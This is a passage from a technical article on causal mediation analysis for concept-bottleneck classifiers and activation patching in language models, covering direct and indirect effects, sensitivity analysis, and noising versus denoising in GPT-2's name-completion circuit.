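The choice can change the result by more than a factor of two. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, invents data for a training program that raises students' exam pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting more of them to do homework. Without the program, the extra homework would raise the pass rate by only 3.5 points, less than 8% of the total. But if the program no longer affected homework, its benefit would fall by 14 points, or 30%. The difference of 10.5 points is the mediated interaction, which arises because homework helps much more when combined with the program. Pearl describes the 30% as the part of the effect "owed to" mediation, which measures how far mediation was necessary for the effect. He describes the smaller share as the part "explained by" mediation, which measures how far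 it was sufficient.

**Counting the interaction toward the concepts** gives the total indirect effect, which is 75% in the bird example. This credits the concepts with everything that would not have happened if they had stayed the same. It is the usual convention in epidemiology, and a reasonable one, because the mediated interaction can't occur unless the mediator changes. For a concept layer, however, it can be misleading. In the AND model, the concepts would get 100% of the credit, yet a person who saw only the crest value couldn't predict the output.

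Pearl also objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. That makes the two parts add up by definition, but it compares effects measured under different conditions. In the bird example, the direct effect of 0.20 is measured with the sparrow's concepts in place, and the indirect effect of 0.60 with the cardinal photograph in place.

**Counting the interaction toward the bypass** gives the concepts the pure indirect effect, 37.5%, and the bypass the remaining 62.5%. Under this choice, the concepts explain only what they can produce while the rest of the input stays at baseline. This is the cautious choice for an auditor when the interaction has the same sign as the total effect. In the OR model, though, it gives the concepts 100% and the bypass nothing, even though the bypass could have produced the whole effect by itself. An auditor can get a cautious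 figure by computing the direct effect both ways and using the larger one.

The right choice also depends on what someone plans to do with the model. Pearl makes this argument about racial differences in earnings. The total indirect effect is the largest reduction in the earnings gap to expect from making education equal, and the total direct effect is the largest to expect from ending discrimination in hiring. Correcting a concept model's concepts by hand is like making education equal. Changing the cardinal's concept values to the sparrow's lowers the probability by 0.60, the total indirect effect. Freezing the side path at its sparrow value is like ending hiring discrimination, and it lowers the probability by 0.50, the total direct effect. The 0.30 that remains is the pure indirect effect.

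**Reporting the mediated interaction separately** avoids the choice. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that researchers usually treat it as a nuisance when it can describe a real mechanism. They compare reversible and irreversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. This is mediated interaction, because the damage leads to disease only while the cause is present. Radiation that damages the ovaries or testes can cause infertility long after exposure ends, which is pure mediation. A single indirect effect would hide this difference, which determines whether removing the cause still helps once the damage has begun.

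Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same position on neural networks and recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic. For a concept layer, a large interaction is a warning that the concept values can't be interpreted without knowing what the side path does.

Reporting the parts separately can make the percentages hard to interpret. In the OR model, the three parts are 100%, 100% and −100% of the total, so they can't be read as shares. Even when all the parts are positive, summary percentages can overlap. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* counts the mediated interaction in both the "percentage mediated" and the percentage due to interaction. For the bird classifier, these would be 75% and 50%, and adding the controlled direct effect of 12.5% would bring the total to 137.5%.

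Splitting the interaction evenly would remove the overlap, giving the concepts 0.45 and the bypass 0.35. But it would also give each of them 50% in both the AND model and the OR model, so it would not show the difference that matters most to someone who wants to correct a concept.

Reporting the three parts separately seems the best option for neural networks, since it requires only one more run per pair than measuring the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect. If readers need a single statement, a range is more accurate than either figure alone. Between 37.5% and 75% of the classifier's response passes through its concepts, depending on the state of the side path. Interactions, like direct effects, can cancel in the average, so the results for individual pairs matter. If a model behaves like the AND model on half of the pairs and like the OR model on the other half, the average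 interaction is zero and the average direct and indirect effects are 0.5 each. The effects of the two paths then appear to add up exactly, even though the paths interact on every pair.

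## What must be assumed, and how sensitive are the estimates?

The four runs of the bird classifier needed no statistical assumptions, because researchers could combine any photograph with any concept values. They can't do this if a company releases only logs of a model's inputs, concept scores and outputs, or if the concept values come from people who labeled the photographs. They then have to estimate the result of the run with the cardinal photograph and the sparrow's concepts, as epidemiologists do for patients.

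### Four assumptions

Suppose an auditor has logs for thousands of bird photographs and wants to know how much of a visible crest's effect on the probability of "cardinal" passes through the model's "has crest" score. Snow in the background might raise the crest score and also, through the side path, the probability of "cardinal". The snow is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. A regression on the logs would attribute some of the snow's effect to the crest score.

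Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, list the four assumptions that Pearl used to rule out such problems:

1. No unmeasured variable confounds the exposure and the outcome.
2. No unmeasured variable confounds the exposure and the mediator.
3. No unmeasured variable confounds the mediator and the outcome.
4. The outcome under one exposure, with the mediator set to any value, is independent of the value the mediator would have taken under the other exposure.

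All four apply among cases with the same measured background characteristics. If they hold, the average of Y(a, M(a')) within such a group is

Σ E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a'),

where the sum runs over the mediator values m. For example, suppose the probability of "cardinal" in cardinal photographs averages 0.9 when the crest score is high and 0.3 when it is low, and 10% of sparrow photographs have a high crest score. The estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36.

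Randomly assigning the exposure guarantees the first two assumptions. For example, if the auditor digitally added crests to randomly chosen photographs, snow would be equally common with and without a crest. But the snow could still affect both the crest score and the output, so the third assumption would remain in doubt.

The formula also requires every mediator value to be possible under each exposure (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010, *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*). A deterministic network violates this assumption if the exposure is the whole photograph, because each photograph produces exactly one set of concept values. The auditor therefore has to define the exposure more coarsely, for example as "shows a crest", but then everything else in the photograph becomes a possible confounder.

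### Why a perfect trial is not enough

The fourth assumption is the cross-world one, and even a trial that randomizes both the exposure and the mediator can't guarantee it. An invented version of the aspirin example shows why. Nobody recovers without the drug. The drug cures half the patients only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they don't. Everyone on the drug gets a headache and takes aspirin, while only half the patients would take aspirin without the drug.

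The drug cures 50% of patients, so its total effect is 50 percentage points. The natural direct effect depends on who takes aspirin anyway. If the patients who need aspirin for the drug to work are the ones who take it anyway, everyone would recover on the drug with their usual aspirin habits, so the natural direct effect is 100 points and the total indirect effect is −50. If the other patients are the ones who take it, nobody would recover, so the natural direct effect is 0 and the total indirect effect is +50.

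In both cases, if a trial randomizes the drug, 50% of patients recover with it and none without it, and if the trial also randomizes aspirin, 50% recover on the drug with or without aspirin. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need some other way to identify the two kinds of patient. Daniel (2016) points out in *Causal mediation analysis* that not even a hypothetical experiment would make the cross-world assumption true by design.

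### The recanting witness

The cross-world assumption also fails when the exposure changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure, which leads patients to take more aspirin and also slows their recovery. To find Y(a, M(a')), we would need a patient's blood pressure on the drug for the direct path and off the drug for the path through aspirin, but the patient can't have both at once. Such a variable is called a "recanting witness", and Imai and colleagues credit Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) with showing that measuring it doesn't solve the problem.

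Researchers then need a further assumption, such as the one Robins proposed, that the exposure's direct effect on each person is the same at every value of the mediator. This assumption is hard to justify for a neural network because it rules out the interactions between the concepts and the side path described earlier.

Most networks contain many recanting witnesses. For instance, an early layer that detects edges and colors may feed both the concept layer and the side path. This is a serious obstacle in logged data, but it doesn't matter when researchers can overwrite the concepts. They can insert concept values stored from a run on the sparrow into a run on the cardinal, while the side path still receives what the early layer computes from the cardinal.

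### Effects that avoid the cross-world assumption

Interventional effects are defined by giving each patient an aspirin dose drawn at random from the doses that similar patients would take without the drug, rather than the dose that patient would have taken without it. In the aspirin example, half of the patients would get aspirin at random and half would recover on the drug. The interventional direct effect is therefore 50 points and the interventional indirect effect is 0, whichever patients take aspirin anyway.

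Researchers can estimate these numbers without the cross-world assumption, but the numbers describe populations more than mechanisms. The indirect effect is 0 even though aspirin determines whether each patient recovers. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, accept that natural effects may be closer to the idea of a mechanism. But they argue that interventional effects are more useful for policy, because researchers can use them to predict what would happen if, say, a program changed how much a population smokes.

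Earlier versions of the interventional effects didn't always add up to the total effect. Vansteelandt and Daniel defined them so that they do, even with several mediators. They split the total effect into a direct part, a part for each mediator, and a remainder for changes in how the mediators occur together.

The remainder can matter a lot. Smoking in pregnancy is linked to asthma only in children with a certain genotype, so a program that reduced smoking only among mothers whose children lack that genotype would prevent no asthma. The part for smoking would still suggest a benefit, because it is calculated as if smoking and genotype were independent. The remainder corrects this. Drawing values independently for concepts such as "has crest" and "has red plumage" causes the same problem, because it ignores how often they occur together.

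Estimating an interventional effect in a network means replacing the cardinal's concept values with those of a randomly chosen sparrow photograph. This makes sense when a photograph has no natural counterpart to compare it with.

Moreno-Betancur (2020) notes that nobody could carry out the change that a natural effect describes unless the treatment separates into components that act through different pathways. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser build their interventionist reading of mediation on such a separation. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of cigarette smoke harms it only in other ways. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the direct effect of smoking, without referring to the blood pressure smokers would have had if they hadn't smoked.

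This separation is easy in some concept models. If the concept predictor and the side path are separate networks that each receive the photograph, researchers can give the sparrow photograph to one and the cardinal photograph to the other. The output is then exactly Y(a, M(a')). If the two networks share early layers, researchers can run those layers once for each photograph.

### What access to the network settles

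| Requirement | Researchers can set the input and the concepts | Researchers have only logs, labels or probe readings |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding of the input change | Met, because they choose the input | Doubtful unless someone randomized the change |
| No confounding of concepts and output | Met, because they overwrite the concepts | Requires measuring every common cause |
| Cross-world independence | Not needed, because they can run the combination | Untestable |
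| Accurate concept values | Met for the model's own values | Doubtful |
| Values that match their names | Not settled | Not settled |
| Results that apply to ordinary inputs | Not settled, because the combination may be unfamiliar to the model | Not settled |

The classical problems return when the mediator in the analysis is not the value the model uses. An annotator's "has crest" label describes the photograph and may differ from the model's own crest value. A probe reads a concept from the activations with some error. Logs contain the values the model used, but nobody has varied them independently of the rest of the model.

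### How strong would hidden confounding have to be?

If the third assumption may be false, a sensitivity analysis can show how much confounding it would take to change the conclusion. Imai and colleagues developed one for a linear model:

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

T is the exposure, such as whether the photograph shows a crest. The errors ε₂ and ε₃ contain everything else that affects the mediator and the outcome, respectively. If snow raises both the crest score and the output, the errors are correlated. This correlation, ρ, is the sensitivity parameter, and it is zero if there is no confounding.

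The analysis also uses a regression of the outcome on the exposure alone, with error ε₁. If someone randomized the exposure, the indirect effect is

(β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))],

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and ρ̃ is the correlation between them. Researchers can estimate everything in this formula from the data except ρ. The effect is zero when ρ̃/√(1 − ρ̃²) = ρ/√(1 − ρ²). Both sides are the same increasing function, so this happens only when ρ = ρ̃.

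Suppose β₂ = 1, σ₁ = 2, σ₂ = 1 and ρ̃ = 0.5, and the total effect of the crest is 1.5 in log-odds. The results for several values of ρ are:

| ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.54 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.70 | 2.20 |

An auditor who assumed no confounding would report that a third of the response bypasses the crest score. Assuming a correlation ρ of 0.3 instead would raise that estimate to about 70%. We can't determine from the data which figure is right, because every value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits them equally well.

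Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment with 136 students. Each student watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval included zero. The indirect effect through concern about public order was −0.51, and it would be zero only if ρ were −0.68.

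A single confounder could produce that correlation by explaining 68% of the unexplained variation in the mediator and the same share in the outcome, since ρ² is the product of the two shares. It would also have to increase one and decrease the other. Conservative ideology, the most obvious candidate, probably increases both concern about public order and tolerance for the Klan, so it would not reverse the result.

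Other findings are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examines whether migration explains changes in the number of doctors after fires in Australia. The estimated indirect effects reach zero at a correlation of only about 0.10, and their intervals include zero even assuming no confounding.

The ρ analysis covers only confounders that the exposure does not affect. It covers the background of a photograph if someone added the crest at random, but not an early layer that responds to the crest. The original linear model also describes many networks poorly. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) extends the method to non-normal errors and to interactions between exposure and mediator, with a separate correlation for each exposure group. Those correlations still can't be estimated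 from the data, and when errors are non-normal, a correlation of zero no longer rules out confounding.

### Bounds and the mediational E-value

Ding and VanderWeele's method measures effects as ratios of probabilities and doesn't assume a linear model. It describes the unmeasured confounder U with two numbers. RR_UY is the largest factor by which U can change the probability of the outcome among exposed cases with the same mediator value. RR_AU measures how strongly the exposure and U are associated among cases with the same mediator value.

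That association can exist even if someone randomized the exposure. If a bird without a crest still gets a high crest score, something else, such as snow, probably raised it. Among photographs with high crest scores, snow is therefore more common when the crest is missing.

The two numbers combine into a bounding factor:

BF = (RR_AU × RR_UY) / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1)

The true natural direct effect is at least the observed one divided by BF. In Ding and VanderWeele's example, a genetic variant raises the risk of lung cancer, perhaps partly by making people smoke more. The observed natural direct effect was a ratio of 1.72, with an interval from 1.34 to 2.21. If both parameters were 2, BF would be 4/3 and the true ratio would be at least 1.29.

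We can also ask how large the parameters must be to explain away the direct effect completely. If both equal r, then BF = r²/(2r − 1). Setting this equal to the observed ratio R and solving for r gives

r = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.72 + √(1.72 × 0.72) = 2.83.

This is the mediational E-value. For the lower end of the interval, 1.34, it is 2.02.

*The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* reports E-values for an analysis of how far working conditions, earlier health and habits explain differences in physical health between German workers with more and less education. The E-value of the indirect effect was 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men. According to the study, a confounder associated with both the mediators and health by a factor of 1.92 each could explain away the women's result, but weaker confounding could not.

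An association "weaker" than the E-value can still be enough to explain away the observed ratio if the other association is stronger. By the formula above, an E-value of 1.92 corresponds to an observed ratio of about 1.30, so factors of 3 and 1.53 would also be enough. Sjölander and Waernbaum have since improved the bounds for this problem in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*.

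A high E-value is reassuring only if strong confounders are unlikely. Strong confounders are common in photographs, since the background alone can be a good clue to a bird's species. The bound above also gives only a minimum for the direct effect. It can show that an apparent bypass is probably real, but an auditor who wants to rule out a large bypass needs a maximum.

### When the concept is measured with error

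Measurement error can create an apparent bypass even without confounding. Suppose the output equals the true concept value, so nothing bypasses it, and the exposure raises that value by 1. The true indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0. But researchers have only a noisy measurement of the concept, such as a probe reading, with a reliability of 0.7 within exposure groups. In each group, 70% of the measurement's variance comes from the true concept and 30% from random noise.

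Because of the noise, a regression of the output on the exposure and the measured concept gives the concept a coefficient of 0.7 instead of 1. The exposure raises the measured concept by 1 on average, so the estimated indirect effect is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total effect is still 1, so the regression assigns the remaining 0.3 to the direct path. Collecting more data reduces the variance of these estimates but not their bias.

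In general, the false direct effect is (1 − reliability) times the true indirect effect. It can also cancel out a real bypass. If the side path lowered the output by 0.3 in the same example, the estimated direct effect would be exactly zero.

If the reliability is known, dividing the concept's coefficient by it recovers the true value, since 0.7/0.7 = 1. But a researcher who assumed a reliability of 0.8 would get 0.875 and still report a false direct effect of 0.125, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation over a range of plausible reliabilities.

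The correction also assumes that the noise is unrelated to everything else. Yes-or-no labels break this assumption because the true value determines which error is possible. If a crest is present, for example, an annotator can only err by missing it. The errors may also depend on the exposure, for instance if annotators miss crests more often in photographs of unfamiliar species. The estimated direct effect could then be too large or too small.

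### Correcting confounded concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, tried to remove confounding from the concept labels. They took the 312 attributes annotated photo by photo in the bird dataset and predicted each one from the photograph and, separately, from the species name. For 112 attributes, the prediction from the photograph was more accurate. Noise in the labels could explain this, but so could features of the photograph that influence the annotator and are unrelated to the species. The attributes with the largest differences were all colors, which lighting and surroundings can easily distort.

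In their causal model, the species determines the true concepts and is unrelated to hidden confounders such as lighting, which affect both the photograph and the annotator's labels. These two properties let them use the species as an instrument. The correction replaces each concept label with the value predicted from the species, which averages out the effect of lighting. A network then learns to predict these values from the photograph, and a final step predicts the species from the network's concept predictions. The averaging makes this a version of two-stage regression, a standard method in economics.

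One photograph showed a pelagic cormorant whose back looked green because of reflections, so the annotator marked "green back" as definitely present. The corrected model gave the concept 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the species average of 0.12. With the correction, the right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. In simulated data with known true concepts, the ordinary method remained biased as the sample grew, while the corrected estimates came closer to the truth.

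For the bird data, though, the value predicted from the species is the average label for that species, so the correction removes real differences between birds of the same species along with the errors. It also brings back the problem that Saralajew and colleagues found with shared species labels, since a model can predict the "wing color" of a species from its head. The method also depends on the background being unrelated to the species, which is doubtful when seabirds appear mostly over water.

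In the correction, Bahadori and Heckerman fit the path through the concepts first and then fit a second network only to what is left, so any information available through both paths counts toward the concepts. This is a reasonable way to test whether the concept list is complete, but it doesn't measure a bypass either, because a model with a side path may not use its concepts first.

Two-stage regression could also fail when applied directly to a network's activations, because they have many dimensions. Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) prove in *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* that this direct approach can't recover the right effects when all the variables have many dimensions, even with unlimited data. Using low-dimensional summaries of the variables solves the problem in their linear models.

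### Sensitivity checks for a network

When researchers can overwrite the concepts, they don't need ρ or an E-value. The result can still depend on their choices, so they should vary those choices and report the range.

The **baseline input** can greatly change the estimated share of the effect that bypasses a concept. With the earlier score of 2 × crest + 3 × s + 4 × crest × s and a sparrow as the baseline, the natural direct effect was a third of the total effect. With a blue jay as the baseline, crest is already 1 and only s rises from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 7 and all of it bypasses the crest. It is therefore better to report results separately for each baseline.

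The **concept list** matters because the effect of any concept missing from it counts toward the bypass. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an extreme example, in which a model receives several independent yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". The concepts predict the output perfectly when every input is on the list, but no better than chance when one is missing.

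In a mediation analysis of the same model, the result depends on which inputs are compared. The whole effect passes through the concepts if the two inputs differ only in a listed concept, and bypasses them if the inputs differ only in the missing one. Researchers can test how much the direct effect depends on the choice of concepts by removing each concept from the analysis in turn and by adding plausible new ones.

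For concepts read from activations, the probe direction is another source of uncertainty. Suppose a model stores and uses a concept along one direction, but the probe finds a slightly different one, and the two unit vectors have a dot product of 0.8. Overwriting the probe's direction then removes only 0.8² = 64% of the change that the model uses. The other 36% looks like a bypass, even though it belongs to the named concept. This is the same kind of error as the unreliable measurement above, but it occurs in an experiment with full access.

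Retraining the probe on different examples shows how much the direction and the effects vary. But if all the probes have the same error, the results will agree and still be wrong. Yeh and colleagues point out that even random directions contain some information about the class, so a named direction should carry clearly more of the effect than random ones do.

Finally, the run that defines the natural direct effect may **combine an input with concept values that never occurred together in training**. For example, it may pair a photograph of a cardinal with a sparrow's concept values, which no photograph of a cardinal produces. The output accurately shows what the model does with that combination, but it may be a poor guide to how the model uses its concepts on real photographs. A similar problem arises when a regression extrapolates beyond its data.

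To check for this, researchers can measure how far each combination is from the nearest one in the training data and compare the effects for near and distant combinations. If the natural direct effect were 0.05 for the nearest half and 0.35 for the rest, most of the 0.20 average would come from combinations far from the training data. Choosing more similar pairs, such as two cardinals that differ only in whether the crest is visible, reduces the problem, but the result then covers only that attribute.

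## How does activation patching relate to direct effects?

Overwriting a model's concept values with values from another run is a form of activation patching. Researchers use this technique to find which components of a language model matter for a task. Most report indirect effects, and Mueller and colleagues note that studies use direct effects less often. But many patching experiments already produce the numbers needed to calculate a direct effect.

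### Noising and denoising

A patching experiment usually compares two similar prompts. The "clean" prompt produces the behavior under study, and the "corrupted" prompt differs in a way that changes the answer. In mediation terms, the clean prompt is the changed input a and the corrupted prompt is the baseline a'.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean input and inserts activations from the corrupted one, to see what breaks the behavior. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input and inserts clean activations, to see what restores it. In the bird classifier, with the cardinal as the clean input, the results are:

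| | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | cardinal | sparrow |
| Inserted concept values | sparrow | cardinal |
| Probability of "cardinal" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Indirect effect | total: 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | pure: 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Direct effect from the same run | natural: 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | total: 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The noising run is the same forward pass that defines the natural direct effect. Researchers compare its output with the clean output and report a drop of 0.60. Comparing it with the corrupted output instead would give the bypass, 0.20, without further patching. Readers can therefore estimate the bypass from any study that records the clean, corrupted and noised outputs, even if the researchers never reported it.

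This estimate measures how much of the model's behavior bypasses whatever the researchers patched. If they patched a single attention head, nearly the whole model bypasses it, so we learn little about named concepts. Experiments that replace activations with zeros or averages don't provide this estimate, because the inserted values don't come from a baseline input.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Denoising only one of two components restores nothing if the behavior needs both, as in the AND model, and noising only one breaks nothing if either is enough, as in the OR model.

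### How far apart the two directions can be

The best-studied example is a naming task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". "Mary" is the right answer because that name appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

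Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit, a subset of components that carries out a task. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the corrupted prompts, three different random names replace the originals, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

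Vaidvanathan and colleagues used this circuit to compare noising with denoising. They first prove that, for any single component of a transformer, denoising gives the pure indirect effect and noising gives the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. Information bypasses every attention head through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer.

They then ranked all the heads by each effect and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The results for the smallest GPT-2 were:

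| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | singular or plural noun | 0.996 |
| Naming task | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a gendered word | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | the starting year | 0.513 |
| Naming task | three random names | 0.509 |

The naming task appears twice with only the corrupted prompts changed, and the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509. The correlation also tends to be lower in larger models. With three random names, it was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, so researchers would have listed quite different heads as important depending on whether they denoised or noised.

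### The curvature bound

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Both enter the residual stream as a sum, and a function Ψ turns that sum into the output measure. The interaction is the difference between two effects of the same change δ_M, one with the bypass changed and one without. Each effect is an integral of the slope of Ψ, so their difference is an integral of its curvature:

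INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram).

In the earlier score, 2 × crest + 3 × s + 4 × crest × s, both variables change by 1 and the curvature is 4 everywhere. The formula gives an interaction of 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, as before, and here the bound is also 4.

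The interaction disappears if either the component or its bypass stays the same, or if their effects add up downstream. It is small when the two prompts are similar. This explains why Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction for attention heads when they changed only "she" to "he". When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the inserted activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

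The bound is more useful as an explanation than as an estimate, because running the model four times is much easier than finding the largest curvature of a big network. For concept layers, the bound implies that noising and denoising may agree closely because of the inputs chosen. A model might show almost no interaction for two cardinals that differ only in their crests, yet a large one for a sparrow and a cardinal.

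Some benchmarks also hide the problem. Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers that the program Tracr compiles from code. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these models but fail on a trained one.

### Heads that look important in only one direction

The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) shows how much the direction of patching can matter. Denoising, which inserts its clean activation into the corrupted run, raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest pure indirect effect of any head. But its interaction is −2.281, so its total indirect effect, which noising measures, is only 0.294 and ranks twelfth.

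The heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite problem. L5H5 ranks 19th by denoising, with a pure indirect effect of 0.020, but second by noising, with a total indirect effect of 1.082. Its pure indirect effect is small because information about a repeated name is useless in a run where the rest of the model receives three different names.

A negative interaction like that of L9H9 suggests, but doesn't prove, that other components can do the same job. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over when the name movers are disabled. Four of these backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but disabling the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but disabling the name movers raised its effect from 0.05 to 0.31. A head's interaction with the rest of the model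 therefore doesn't identify which component it interacts with.

These figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs was larger than the size of its average.

Patching several components together adds interactions between them. For two components A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

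effect of noising both = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction.

With more components, every larger group adds another term. These terms can be large enough that noising more heads has a smaller effect. Noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while noising only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Noising all the heads also had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

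Noising the other 118 heads alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help the model while the circuit works. When the circuit is already noised, they push the model toward the wrong name, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction is the first effect minus the second, or −2.52. An auditor who tests concepts in separate groups could run into the same problem, because one group's effect may change sign when another group is set to its baseline values.

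### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, researchers insert its corrupted activation but keep the later heads' outputs fixed. When Wang and colleagues did this for every head, three name movers stood out as raising the logit difference, and two other heads clearly lowered it.

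Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum. The sum after the first layer is f₀(x) + x, and the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each route. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x changes from 0 to 1. The output then rises from 0 to 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Resetting f₀ to its baseline value everywhere gives 1² + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10. Resetting only the copy that goes straight to the output gives 3² + 0 + 1 = 10, a drop of 2. Resetting only the copy that goes through f₁ gives 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, a drop of 8, so most of f₀'s effect on the output goes through f₁.

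In activation patching research, "direct effect" usually refers to a component's effect on the output that doesn't pass through later components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), for example, tests the direct route from one feed-forward block to the output in a model that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The natural direct effect is instead the input's effect on the output that bypasses the concepts. A concept could have no direct effect in the patching sense and still carry the input's whole effect on the output, if it acts through later components.

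Path patching can also measure the bypass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from a claim that only certain routes matter, give all the other routes a different input, and record the average size of the change in output. The "proportion explained" is 1 minus the ratio of this average to the average size of the total effect. If the claim is that only the routes through the concepts matter, the change in output is the natural direct effect. The concepts then explain 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75% of the response starting from the sparrow, but only 1 − 0.50/0.80 = 37.5% starting from the cardinal. Because the measure averages sizes, bypass effects with opposite signs on different inputs don't cancel.

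### What gradients miss

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute when there are thousands to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a small, fixed number of passes. It multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that activation in one of the runs. Mueller and colleagues describe such methods as fast but not always accurate, and not strictly causal, because they don't run the model with the activation set to its other value.

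The gradient estimate can be far off when the output is nonlinear. Suppose the bird classifier's log-odds depend linearly on its concepts, and that keeping the cardinal photograph but switching to the sparrow's concepts lowers the log-odds by 3.04. The probability starts at 0.90, where it falls by about 0.09 per unit of log-odds, so the gradient estimate of the total indirect effect is 0.09 × 3.04 ≈ 0.27. The true value is 0.60. Subtracting the estimate from the total effect of 0.80 would give a bypass of 0.53 instead of 0.20.

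Some improved versions average the gradient over several points between the two values. With enough points, this recovers the exact difference, but each point requires another pass. An overall bypass estimate doesn't need the gradient shortcut, since overwriting a whole concept layer takes only one extra run per pair. Gradients are more useful when researchers want to score many features separately.

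### What counts as the bypass in a concept layer

The measured bypass depends on how much of the model researchers overwrite:

| Overwritten part of a transformer | What remains as the bypass |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer, every word | nothing |
| Residual stream at one layer, one word | the other words |
| Output of one attention or feed-forward block | the residual stream around it |
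| Named directions at one layer, every word | the rest of the layer |

If researchers replace a layer's whole residual stream at every word, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the other input. The direct effect is then zero, whether or not anyone can name what the layer contains. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the full residual vector is a causal bottleneck but generally hard to interpret.

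Patching a concept at a single word leaves other routes open. Suppose a model reads "The bird has a red crest, so it must be a" and researchers replace the crest concept only at the last word. Later layers can still get the information from the earlier word "crest". The effect of that information counts toward the bypass, so it makes sense to replace the concept at every word.

Patching only the named directions can leave most of the layer in the bypass. If a layer has 768 dimensions and the concepts span 20 of them, the other 748 still respond to the changed input. Adding enough directions to span the whole layer would reduce the bypass to zero even if the labels were meaningless. The comparison with random directions is therefore fair only if it uses as many random directions as named ones.

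### Patched states that the model never produces

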